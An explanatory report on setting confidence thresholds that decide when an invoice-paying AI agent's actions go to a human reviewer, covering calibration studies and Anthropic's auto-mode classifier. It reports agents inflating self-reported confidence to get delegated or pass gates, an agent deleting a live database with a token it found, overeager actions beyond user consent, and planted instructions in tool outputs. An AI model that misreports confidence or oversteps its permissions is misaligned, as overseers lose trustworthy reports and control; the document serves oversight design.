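Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, examined a reviewer who replaces the machine's decision instead of just vetoing it. Their classifier predicted whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon on a given day, and a simulated reviewer decided the cases it passed on. Such a reviewer improves overall accuracy only by being more accurate than the classifier on those cases, which here meant above 93%. The combined accuracy was 0.913 with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time and 0.936 with one who was right 95% of the time, compared with 0.927 for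 the classifier alone. Taking the reviewer's accuracy into account when choosing which cases to send reduced the harm from a bad reviewer but couldn't make that reviewer's decisions an improvement.

A poor catch rate is therefore a reason to consider an alternative to review. The company could reject the agent's payment and have a bookkeeper prepare it from scratch, including a call to the supplier. If this costs $12 and practically eliminates errors, it is better than paying at once whenever p is below 0.994. For those payments, it is also better than review by a clerk who catches only 13.6% of errors.

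### The value of waiting

The company could also hold the payment for a day to see whether anything turns up. Suppose this costs $5, and by the next day 60% of wrong payments have come to light, for instance because the supplier has replied to a message sent to the address on file. Holding then saves 0.6(1 − p)L, so it pays for itself whenever p is below 1 − 5/(0.6 × 2,000), or about 0.996. For a payment with p at 0.99, the choices compare as follows:

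| What the company does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pays at once | $20.00 |
| Reviews, clerk catches every error | $4.00 |
| Reviews, clerk catches half | $14.00 |
| Reviews, clerk catches 13.6% | $21.28 |
| Holds for a day, then pays if nothing has come up | $13.00 |
| Refuses, and a bookkeeper prepares the payment afresh | $12.00 |

With a good clerk, review is by far the best choice. With a mediocre one, holding and refusing are both slightly better than review, and with a bad one, review is the worst choice.

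Economists worked out the reasoning behind the delay for a different problem. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developments that permanently change the natural environment. In the two-period version that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out, an owner can develop a piece of land now or leave the decision until later, when the benefits of each use have become clear. An owner who develops now is stuck with the result. An owner who waits can pick whichever use turns out better, and the advantage of choosing with the facts in hand is

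E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of choosing after the news, and the second is the result of choosing before it. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

The same subtraction works for the payment. If paying a correct invoice on time is worth $30 to the company and p is 0.99, paying now is worth an average of 0.99 × $30 − 0.01 × $2,000, or $9.70. Not paying is worth nothing, so paying is the better choice without more information. If a day's delay exposed every error, the company would pay only the correct invoices, for an average of $29.70. Exposing every error is therefore worth $20. Exposing 60% of errors is worth $12, which leaves $7 after the $5 cost of the delay.

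Claude Henry reached a closely related result in 1974. As Rauchs and Willinger put it in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), a rational person who expects more information before later choices will take a less irreversible position today. Their experiment found strong support for this in people's choices. An ordinary comparison of expected costs can miss the effect if it considers only "pay" and "don't pay" and leaves out "don't pay yet".

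Waiting helps, however, only if it brings new information. The OECD's account of the theory lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Similarly, *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that being able to switch plans later helps a planning system only if, before the irreversible outcome, the system observes something that changes which plan is best. This is why scheduled payments need the clerk's morning check.

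Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out another assumption, that the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Some information about a bank account arrives only if the company sends money to it. The company would learn more by sending one cent and having the supplier confirm it than by waiting a week, and it would put almost nothing at risk.

An undo window creates this kind of option. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) says an option is worth keeping only if the expected value of using it exceeds the cost of keeping it. Scheduling payments a day ahead passes this test if the morning check finds enough wrong payments to outweigh the cost of the window.

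### Costs that nobody knows

All of this depends on L, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises the standard objection to cost-based rules, that the costs are usually unknown in practice. The payment's L could be anywhere from $500 to $10,000, which would put the threshold between 0.992 and 0.9996. Across that small range of thresholds, the error rate the company would tolerate differs by a factor of twenty, from 0.8% to 0.04%.

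Guessing the loss too low costs more than guessing it too high, at least until the extra reviews from a high guess begin to wear out the reviewer. Suppose the true loss is $2,000. If the company assumes $500, payments with p just above 0.992 go through without review, and each costs up to $12 more than reviewing it would. If the company assumes $10,000, it reviews some payments that it should have let through and wastes at most $3.20 on each.

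Guesses at the cost of an error tend to be low, partly because people consider only the action itself and forget its consequences. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that in a task with several steps, an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later, so its cost includes all its consequences. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, the right supplier also goes unpaid and may stop deliveries.

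Unreviewed errors can also make later errors more harmful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this effect by having the average harm per action grow with the share of actions that run unreviewed. If the initial harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy in the model is to review about a fifth of actions. At 80%, the cheapest policy is to review almost all of them, even though simply comparing the initial harm with the cost of a review would favor reviewing none. The model treats all actions as equally risky, so it doesn't identify which fifth to review. Still, the result supports adding something to L for any action whose result the agent will read again later, such as an edit to a supplier's record.

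Rare disasters can also lead a company to underestimate L, the average loss. Suppose one wrong payment in 500 is part of a fraud that costs the company $1 million. Such frauds add $2,000 to L, which doubles it and raises the threshold to 0.999. But a company with 50 wrong payments on record has a 90% chance of never having seen such a fraud, so it would estimate L from its own records at half its true value.

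If a loss could close the company, the average loss is the wrong measure, because it makes a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million equal to losing a dollar. A limit on the size of an action handles this better than any threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes such a limit in its rule for when an agent should ask a person. The agent asks before any action that costs more than a set amount, however confident it is. The invoice company could send every payment above $20,000 to two people and calculate a threshold only for the rest.

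Some harms have no obvious price, such as showing one supplier's prices to another. Elkan notes that costs needn't be monetary, but they must be in the same unit as the cost of review. One way to price a harm is to start from a proposed threshold and calculate the price it implies. If a review costs $4 and the reviewer catches everything, a threshold of 0.99 for emails to suppliers implies that a leaked price list costs $400. A manager who can't say what a leak costs can often say at once that $400 is absurd. If every figure seems absurd, the company is probably treating the harm as something to prevent almost regardless of expense, and it should review or refuse every action in that class.

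### Reviewers with limited time

The formula weighs each review separately against its $4 cost and ignores the limit on the clerk's time. Yu and colleagues prove that when reviewers can take only a fixed number of cases, the cheapest policy sends them the ones with the largest expected saving. For the company, the expected saving from one review is (1 − p)hL − r. A clerk who catches half of all errors saves $6 on average by reviewing a payment with p at 0.99, but only $0.48 by reviewing a ledger correction with p at 0.80 and an average loss of $44.80. The payment should therefore come first, even though its confidence score is much higher.

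A review costs more when the clerk's schedule is full, because adding one displaces another. If the least valuable review that still fits into the day saves $6, reviewing another payment costs $10, which is the usual $4 plus the $6 that the displaced review would have saved. With r at $10 and h at 0.5, the payment threshold falls from 0.996 to 0.99, the company's original figure.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, find the same pressure in a mathematical model of a team that divides its time among checking AI drafts, repairing the errors it missed and doing other work. As the queue grows, it makes sense for reviewers to check only the riskier drafts and spend less time on those. They point out that scrutiny then falls when it matters most. Payments can wait, so a full queue is a better reason to hold them, or to slow the agent down, than to let them through.

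Review quality can also suffer when requests come too often or under time pressure, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns, in which case the threshold affects h as well as depending on it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions and a reviewer who was perfect up to a set number of reviews, after which reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending 64% of actions let through 42%.

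As Turan acknowledges, the finding that the best level is below 100% follows almost directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation also used deliberately hard actions and no real reviewers. Still, it shows why the company can't settle h first and the threshold afterwards. If a stricter threshold doubles the clerk's workload, the clerk's catch rate may no longer match the one used in the calculation.

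### Whether 0.998 means anything

There is a reasonable case for ignoring the calculation and reviewing every payment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* requires review for all irreversible actions, whatever the estimated chance of success, and Waghmare and Sufi's policy does the same for their R4 class. A threshold of 0.998 requires a score that can distinguish payments that go wrong once in 500 times from those that go wrong once in 100, and it is doubtful that any available score can. Fraudsters also try to make false invoices look ordinary, so the most expensive errors may have high scores.

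Yu and colleagues faced a milder form of this difficulty. In their main scenario, missing a warm day cost as much as 100 reviews, so the system should have reviewed any prediction of a safe day with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. They trained a separate model to estimate that chance from 1,195 past cases, about 8% of which were errors. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31% and cost more overall. They say a longer record is needed to settle risks near 1%. The payment threshold requires five times finer resolution. But the simple confidence rule worked reasonably well with the same costs, so the result is stronger evidence against training an elaborate risk model on little data than against strict thresholds in general.

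The possible gain from skipping review is also small compared with the possible loss. Suppose a thousand payments score above the threshold. If their true accuracy is 99.95%, skipping review saves $4,000 and adds $1,000 in expected losses, for a net gain of $3,000. If their true accuracy is only 99%, the expected losses rise to $20,000, for a net loss of $16,000. If these are the only two possibilities, the company needs to be at least 84% sure that the accuracy is 99.95% before it lets the payments run without review.

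One reason to keep the threshold is that "always review" is also a threshold, set where no score can reach it, and the formula gives that answer only if reviews are free or the loss is unlimited. With a clerk who catches half of all errors, reviewing the same thousand payments still leaves half the losses, and the company needs to be only 63% sure. If the extra work makes the clerk careless, that figure drops further. Reviewing every payment is also wasteful for small amounts. By the company's figures, an $80 payment has a threshold of 0.90, which a decent score might well support. The company also doesn't have to distinguish 0.9985 from 0.9995, because each payment only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

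On balance, the company should start by reviewing all ordinary payments to outside accounts. The 0.998 figure is more useful for deciding when that review can end than as an initial threshold. A group of payments can go unreviewed only once there is good evidence that fewer than one in 500 are wrong, or one in 250 if the clerk misses half the errors. Small payments to accounts already on file are the natural group to try first, because the loss from an error is lower and a fixed rule can confirm the account number. For ledger corrections, the company can safely use a threshold from the first day. It doesn't know what share of mistakes people notice, so it should assume 80% and set the threshold at 0.91.

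## What the agent's own confidence can and cannot tell the gate

The 0.91 threshold for ledger corrections depends on the score being well calibrated. The easiest way for the operator to get a score is to ask the agent to include one in the same reply as its proposed edit, which requires no data from past cases.

### Four ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for the probability that its action is right. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before each task, from the instruction alone, and averaged five estimates per task. Other researchers ask at every tool call, or in a separate call afterwards. The wording matters. Asked "How likely is this to work?", an agent may give a high number because it is nearly certain that the bank will accept a transfer, even if it has little reason to think that the account belongs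 to the supplier.

Another way to measure confidence is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, the pieces of text it writes. In *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) do this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They average the logarithms of the token probabilities, add 3 and divide by 3. A reply scores 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1.

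The score can be misleadingly high because most of a tool call is fixed format. Suppose the invoice agent's payment call has 40 tokens. The model assigns a probability of 1 to each of the 36 tokens that are brackets and field names, and 0.5 to each of the four that spell out the account number. The average log probability is then −0.07 and the score is 0.98, although the model's own probabilities give that account number only a one in sixteen chance of being correct.

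Liu and colleagues describe this dilution and the narrow bands of scores that result. In text-based agent tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, simple operations scored 0.93 to 0.97, and those needing specific knowledge scored 0.83 to 0.90. For an agent with notes from earlier sessions, lowering the threshold from 0.93 to 0.85 raised the share of calls the small model kept from 14% to 100%. The benchmark had only 20 model calls and no screen-clicking, so the bands for real computer use may differ, but a threshold that works for a chatbot could be useless for an agent. Liu and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the tokens that carry the decision, which for a payment would be the amount and the account number.

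Some commercial models don't expose token probabilities, but the operator can still run the model several times and count how often its proposals agree. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) rewords the prompt three times and takes the share of answers that match the original one. With three rewordings, that share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a threshold of 0.91 requires all three to match. With fewer than 500 samples, the payment threshold of 0.998 would require all of them to agree.

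Agreement among samples measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is right. If a fraudster has changed the account number on an invoice, every sample will copy the wrong number and agreement will be perfect.

Operators who run an open-weight model can also train a classifier on the model's internal state, as Alves and Vermeersch did for question answering. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested two such methods on agents working in Bash, SQL and Python, using Qwen-14B, Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-6.7B. Both methods predicted success better than scores based on the models' output, but operators still have to fit them to known outcomes.

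### How accurate models are about themselves

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose theorems the previous section used, also tested eight models, two each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. Each model made a prediction with a known answer, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate it to a person. They never asked a model to state its confidence as a number.

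In one version of the test, the prompt stated how often such predictions are right, for example 91% of the time. Plotting each model's escalation rate against the stated accuracy gives a curve, and the model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. In the other version, the prompt left the statistic out. The point on the model's curve with the same escalation rate then gives the accuracy that its behavior implies.

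Implied accuracy was higher than real accuracy in 201 of 304 pairs of model and condition, or 66%. Individual models' average implied accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average implied accuracy of 80% was close to its real 78% because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Those errors ranged from 38 points too low in one group of loan decisions to 27 points too high in one group of toxic comments. An invoice agent could likewise be too cautious about ledger corrections and too bold about payments, and a check on the average would miss both problems.

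The implicit thresholds varied even more. GPT-5-mini's was about 53% and GPT-5-nano's about 91%. Those of Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were above 100%, so the fitted line implies that they would escalate more than half of their decisions even when certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. If the company lets the agent decide when to ask for help, replacing its model with another from the same family could greatly change the clerk's workload, even if nobody changes a setting.

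Next, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, so the right threshold for acting was 75% confidence. They also tried letting the models reason more. The table shows how often each model made the better choice under that ratio.

| Change from the basic test | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
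| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. Fine-tuning, or further training, on worked calculations of the expected cost helped far more. Qwen then chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of task left out of the training.

That result is less useful to a gate than it looks, because the prompt still supplied the accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed it, the model used its own estimate, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio its choices were right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught the model to compare an accuracy with a threshold, which ordinary software can already do, but not to estimate how often it is right.

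### Long tasks and tools

Agents do worse than these single predictions suggest on tasks with many steps. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still much too high.

Across the experiments in their August 2026 survey, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict correctness better than the number of steps taken so far. In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions by looking up articles, taking at most six steps per question. After each step, it estimated the probability that its final answer would be correct. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.59, against 0.56 for a baseline that used only the step number, and the difference was not statistically significant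 after correction for multiple comparisons. The baseline had the better Brier score, 0.228 against 0.251.

They also found that the agent went from underconfident to overconfident during a run, which the overall figures hid. Its estimates averaged 17 points below its success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. Recalibrating all the steps together cut the overall calibration gap from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, so the size of the gap there is uncertain, but the trend across the run was clear. This pattern is a concern for the invoice company because its agent pays at the end of a task, after reading the invoice and matching it to an order.

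(These estimates concern the whole task, whereas a gate needs the chance that one action is right. Multiplying the scores of single actions doesn't convert one into the other, because errors at successive steps are linked.)

The kind of tool an agent uses also affects how confident it is in its wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with either web search or a code interpreter, and measured its confidence in its wrong answers to questions it missed both with and without the tool. On one set of factual questions, average confidence rose from 0.88 without search to 0.90 with it, and to 0.95 after the model was trained to use it. On a set of math problems, average confidence fell from 0.97 without the code interpreter to 0.91 with it, and to 0.89 after training.

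Search did raise the model's accuracy on the factual questions after training, from 15.5% to 43.1%, but it also made the model more confident in its remaining mistakes. A confidence of 0.89 is far too high for a set of answers that are all wrong. Xuan and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to noisy search results, whereas running code gives a definite result that can expose an error. An invoice agent does both kinds of work, and its confidence might be more reliable after it has added up the line items with a calculator than after it has found a supplier's bank details on a website.

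Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. Xuan and colleagues rewarded search agents for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers, which cut calibration error by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17% in relative terms. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a similar method for agents with 7 billion parameters in simulated text environments. Those agents mostly learned which tasks they tend to fail, and there was little sign that they learned which attempts at the same task would fail. An invoice agent trained this way might learn that handwritten invoices are risky, but it would be less help in finding the one it had misread among ten similar handwritten invoices.

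Most of these results come from small or older models, and the confidence of stronger models may be a better guide to whether they are right. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, which makes their confidence harder to test. When Sethi gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60 arithmetic problems in October 2026, it got only four wrong. Token probabilities ranked the answers with an AUROC of 0.82, but the confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 1.00, or from about chance to perfect. A company that adopts a new model has to measure the model's confidence again, using many of the company's own invoices.

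### Agreement finds errors without fixing them

Having the agent try again whenever its samples disagree may not remove the need for the clerk. Sethi tested this on Qwen2.5-3B in a simulated house, where the agent had to find and handle objects. The share of matching answers ranked successful runs above failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990, but the agent succeeded at the same 11 of 30 tasks as without the check and used more than four times as many model calls.

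Retrying helps only if it repairs more than it spoils:

net gain = flagged actions × (share wrong × share of those repaired − share right × share of those spoiled)

Suppose disagreement flags 100 payments, of which 20 are wrong. If a second attempt fixes a quarter of the wrong ones and spoils one in twenty of the other 80, it fixes five payments and spoils four. Even if the score ranked the payments well, the company would gain only one correct payment from 100 retries.

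Sethi's arithmetic test on the newer DeepSeek model can't show whether retrying works better there. The three methods that could replace an answer based on a score never replaced one on any of the 60 problems. Even a perfect method could have changed only the four wrong answers, and the statistical test needed six changes to detect an effect.

This doesn't make agreement a worse score for the gate, because the gate only has to select which actions the clerk sees, and the clerk corrects any errors. But it does mean the company can't count a retry as a review.

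### Whether confidence governs what a model does

If a model reliably held back when it was unsure, a gate would be partly redundant. There is good evidence that confidence influences what models do, but also that they fail to act on it when the stakes rise.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on factual questions with four possible answers. They first measured each model's confidence, then repeated the questions with an option to decline. The models tended to decline questions on which their confidence had been low. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%, and its confidence predicted its choices far better than question difficulty did.

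Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence was the cause by changing it directly. They measured how Gemma's internal activity differed between confident and unconfident answers, then added that difference to the model's activity while it worked, or subtracted it. The share of questions that Gemma declined fell to 7% with the strongest push towards confidence and rose to 66.5% with the strongest push away from it.

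But a signal can control behavior without being accurate. When the push raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 34% to 93%, accuracy among its answers fell only from 59% to 54%, so it did almost as well on the questions it had been declining as on the rest. In all four models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, but it still helped predict when the models would decline.

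Models also followed explicit thresholds only loosely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at an instructed threshold of just 46%. With the instruction that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tested 20 rewordings, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

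*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favorable result for ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt explained the scoring: a correct answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of λ, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 10 gives a threshold of 0.91, the same as the company's threshold for ledger corrections, and a penalty of 100 gives 0.99.

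The models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. They could have used their confidence to decide when to decline, but they didn't, and telling them to do so made no real difference. Their stated confidence stayed the same as the penalty changed, as it should, since a higher penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right.

Wang and colleagues then applied the λ/(1 + λ) rule externally to each model's stated confidence. This improved every model's score on a benchmark of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But none of the ten models reached zero, the score for declining every question, so the best policy for questions that hard was to decline them all, the equivalent of sending everything to the clerk.

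The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because they tested different things. Kumaran and colleagues asked which questions a model declines, and mostly used prompts that urged caution or named a threshold. Wang and colleagues asked whether a model becomes more cautious as the consequences of mistakes get worse, which requires it to work out the threshold for itself. GPT-5-mini was tested both in that study and in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's, where stating the consequences did improve its choices. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's prompt also told the model how accurate it was likely to be, which may explain the difference, although the tasks also differed. This explanation is consistent with the results for the fine-tuned Qwen model, which went wrong as soon as it had to supply its own accuracy estimate.

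In either case the company should do the comparison in software, outside the model. An agent told to "ask if you are less than 91% sure" may apply another threshold, or none, and the threshold may change when somebody rewords the prompt.

### When the number decides what the agent may do

In all the tests of stated confidence so far, the number the model gave had few consequences for it. In a gate, a higher number gets the action executed, so anything that pushes the agent towards finishing its task can also push the number up.

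Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyze this as a game between a user and an agent. For each task, the user can do the work herself, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay the agent a smaller fee and risk failure. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, reports "high" or "low", and collects the fee whenever she delegates, even if it then fails. She should delegate if the chance of success is above

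1 − (effort saved by delegating, net of the fee)/(value of success).

This has the same form as the gate's threshold, except that the saving from delegation replaces the cost of a review and the value of success replaces the loss.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees how it performs only when she delegates. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round game, because an agent seeking fees can do better by misreporting. If the user expected honest reports, she would attribute a failure after a "high" report to bad luck, so an agent with a hard task could report "high", collect the fee and keep its reputation. The less the agent values the second round, the stronger its reason to exaggerate. An agent can also gain by reporting "low" on an easy task, but only if the user thinks that honest agents are in the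 minority.

Arghal and colleagues then put a current language model in the agent's place. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so a false report couldn't be an honest mistake. It reported "high" on 98% of the tasks it was likely to complete and on 56% of those it was likely to fail.

Suppose an agent that reports this way faces 100 payments, half of them hard. It reports "high" on about 77, of which 28 are hard. The company can learn from experience that "high" means less than it seems to and attach a lower number to it, but it still can't tell which 28 payments are the hard ones. Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who takes the false reports at face value loses 68% of what she could have gained by delegating. About 71% of that loss remains even if she knows exactly how the agent misreports.

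The effect also appeared when the model judged its own chances on real tasks, which were multiple-choice math questions. When asked outside the game, it stated an average confidence of 0.82 and got 73% right. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 0.096 to 0.192, and the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers halved, from 0.285 to 0.139. When it stated 0.90 or more, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it. A company that fitted its threshold on data collected before the gate existed could therefore expect 87% accuracy and get 74%.

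The experiment gave the model an explicit stake in being chosen, whereas an invoice agent earns no fee. The experiment shows that a model will distort its reports when it has a reason to, and a company could give its agent a reason by accident. The company might mention in the prompt that low scores delay the payment, or choose between versions of the agent by how many payments pass without review. It might also train the agent on completed tasks and count anything sent to the clerk as incomplete.

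A small reward for passing the gate is enough to train an agent to overstate its confidence. In the scheme that Xuan and colleagues designed, a right answer stated with confidence q earns 1 + a(1 − (1 − q)²), and a wrong one loses bq². If a and b are equal, the agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. If both are 1 and a correction has a 0.85 chance of being right, stating 0.91 lowers the agent's average score by (0.91 − 0.85)², or 0.0036 points. If passing the gate adds more than that, training will favor the false 0.91. Small exaggerations lose the fewest points, and they are enough to get an action just below the threshold past the gate.

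The company can leave the threshold out of the agent's prompt, ask for its confidence score in a separate call that doesn't mention the gate, and avoid rewarding the agent for passing the gate. It should also compare scores with outcomes again once the gate is running. A capable agent may still work out what the score is for, which is one reason to get a score from a judge that ignores what the agent says about itself.

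### Permission is a separate question

An action can be right, in the sense used so far of doing what the company wants, and still be one the agent isn't allowed to take. Suppose a supplier really has changed banks, and the agent is 99.9% sure of it. If the company requires a phone call before the first payment to a new account, the agent still isn't allowed to pay without one.

The PocketOS deletion shows that a call can be very likely to succeed without being authorized. The command did exactly what it was supposed to do, so a score for "will this call succeed?" would have been high and accurate. But nobody had given the agent permission to delete a live database with a token it had happened to find.

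The gate should therefore check permission against the company's own records, such as the payment limit, the list of approved accounts and any sign-off on the new bank details. These checks mostly give yes-or-no answers, and a confidence score should never override a no. The agent's statement that a payment was approved isn't evidence of permission either, because the agent may have read "The finance manager approved this" in a fraudster's email.

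The distinction also affects how the company labels past cases. If it marks every payment that reached the right supplier as a success, including those made without the phone call, any score fitted to those labels won't penalize skipping the call.

### Where the agent's number is useful

The safest way to use the agent's own confidence is to require review when it is low, but never to waive review because it is high. If a ledger correction passes the gate on a different score but the agent's confidence is only 0.4, the company can still send the correction to a bookkeeper. If the agent overstates its confidence, the company may miss some errors this extra check would have caught, but any correction that runs would have run without the check too. If the agent understates its confidence, the company pays $4 for each unnecessary review.

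Low confidence can also make the agent reconsider an action before it reaches the gate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), the agent states its confidence and its doubts at every step. If its confidence is below a threshold, typically set at 0.8 or higher, the agent is shown its doubts and proposes three new actions. Each distinct action is scored by adding up the confidence of every proposal for it and dividing by three, so an action scores well only if the agent proposes it repeatedly and with high confidence. If even the best score is too low, the agent tries again with its full history instead of only the most recent steps.

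On simulated household tasks, this reduced the calibration error of the agent's final confidence from 0.31 to 0.17. Zhang and colleagues also report better task performance, whereas Sethi's retries changed nothing. Feeding the doubts back may explain the difference, since Sethi's method simply drew another answer. Because the results differ, an operator should count how many actions the extra calls repair and how many they spoil before paying for them.

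Another good use of the agent's confidence score is ordering the clerk's queue, which requires only discrimination. If the clerk reviews every payment, the company can use the score to choose which ones the clerk sees first, while still fresh. But this works only among similar actions of similar value. To rank an $80 payment against one for $100,000, the company needs the expected loss from each, which requires a roughly calibrated score.

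Finally, the agent's stated confidence can be one input to a fitted score. The company would fit a simple statistical model to past invoices with known outcomes to predict whether an action was right. The inputs might include the amount, whether the account is already on file, the number of steps the agent took, how closely repeated samples agreed, and the agent's stated confidence. The model weights each input by how much it improves the prediction. If the agent states 0.95 for every action, that number gets no weight. If its confidence is informative only for ledger corrections, the company can fit a separate model for those.

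The step count belongs on that list because, in Lin and colleagues' experiment, it did about as well as the agent's own opinion and required no extra work to collect. An account check belongs there for a better reason: it adds a fact from outside the conversation, and the agent can't improve the result by sounding sure. The weights hold only for the agent that produced the data, so the company must refit them when it changes the model, the prompt or what the agent gains from a high number.

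## Scores from a separate model that judges the action

A fitted score can include the agent's stated confidence as one of several inputs, but an operator can also ignore the agent's opinion and get the score from another model. A language model can judge the proposed action using written instructions. A risk model trained on labeled examples can estimate the chance of harm. A run-level predictor uses measurements from the whole task, such as how the agent's token probabilities changed from step to step.

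### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes auto mode, in which a classifier gives most of these approvals instead of the user.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately, and so do actions allowed by the user's narrow rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules such as "allow any Python command", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, since the user can review them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

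The classifier is itself a Claude model, with instructions on what to block, what to exempt and how to tell what the user has authorized. In the first stage, it gives a one-token answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if the model allows it. If the model flags the action, it rereads the same material and reasons before giving a final verdict.

Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. An explanation such as "this is safe because the user approved it earlier" could mislead the classifier, and an attacker could plant instructions in tool outputs such as web pages. When Anthropic added the explanations and outputs, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things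 that users had plainly asked for.

A drawback of this design is that if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent got that ID from a query or made it up.

### Two stages, two thresholds

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent did something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized. A third test used 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

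| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged, so adding it can only let more actions through. In effect, the classifier produces a risk score of 0 if the first stage allows the action, 1 if the first stage flags it and the second clears it, and 2 if both flag it. Blocking everything scored 1 or above gives the results in the middle column of the table. Anthropic chose the laxer threshold, which blocks only the 2s and gives the results in the right-hand column.

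That choice lets through actions that score 1. Subtracting one column from the other shows that 8.1% of harmless actions and 10.4% of overeager ones get that score, so an action that scores 1 is only slightly more likely than average to be overeager. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, about 809 harmless calls and one dangerous call in every 10,000 will score 1.

If a review costs $4 and a loss costs $2,000, as with the invoice company's payments, reviewing the 1s would save money only if more than one in 500 of them were dangerous. That would require about one in 640 of all calls to be dangerous. The one-in-640 figure is very rough because the 10.4% represents only about five actions.

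In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A better estimate of danger wouldn't have prevented these misses. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every version did more harm than good.

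### What the vendors have reported since

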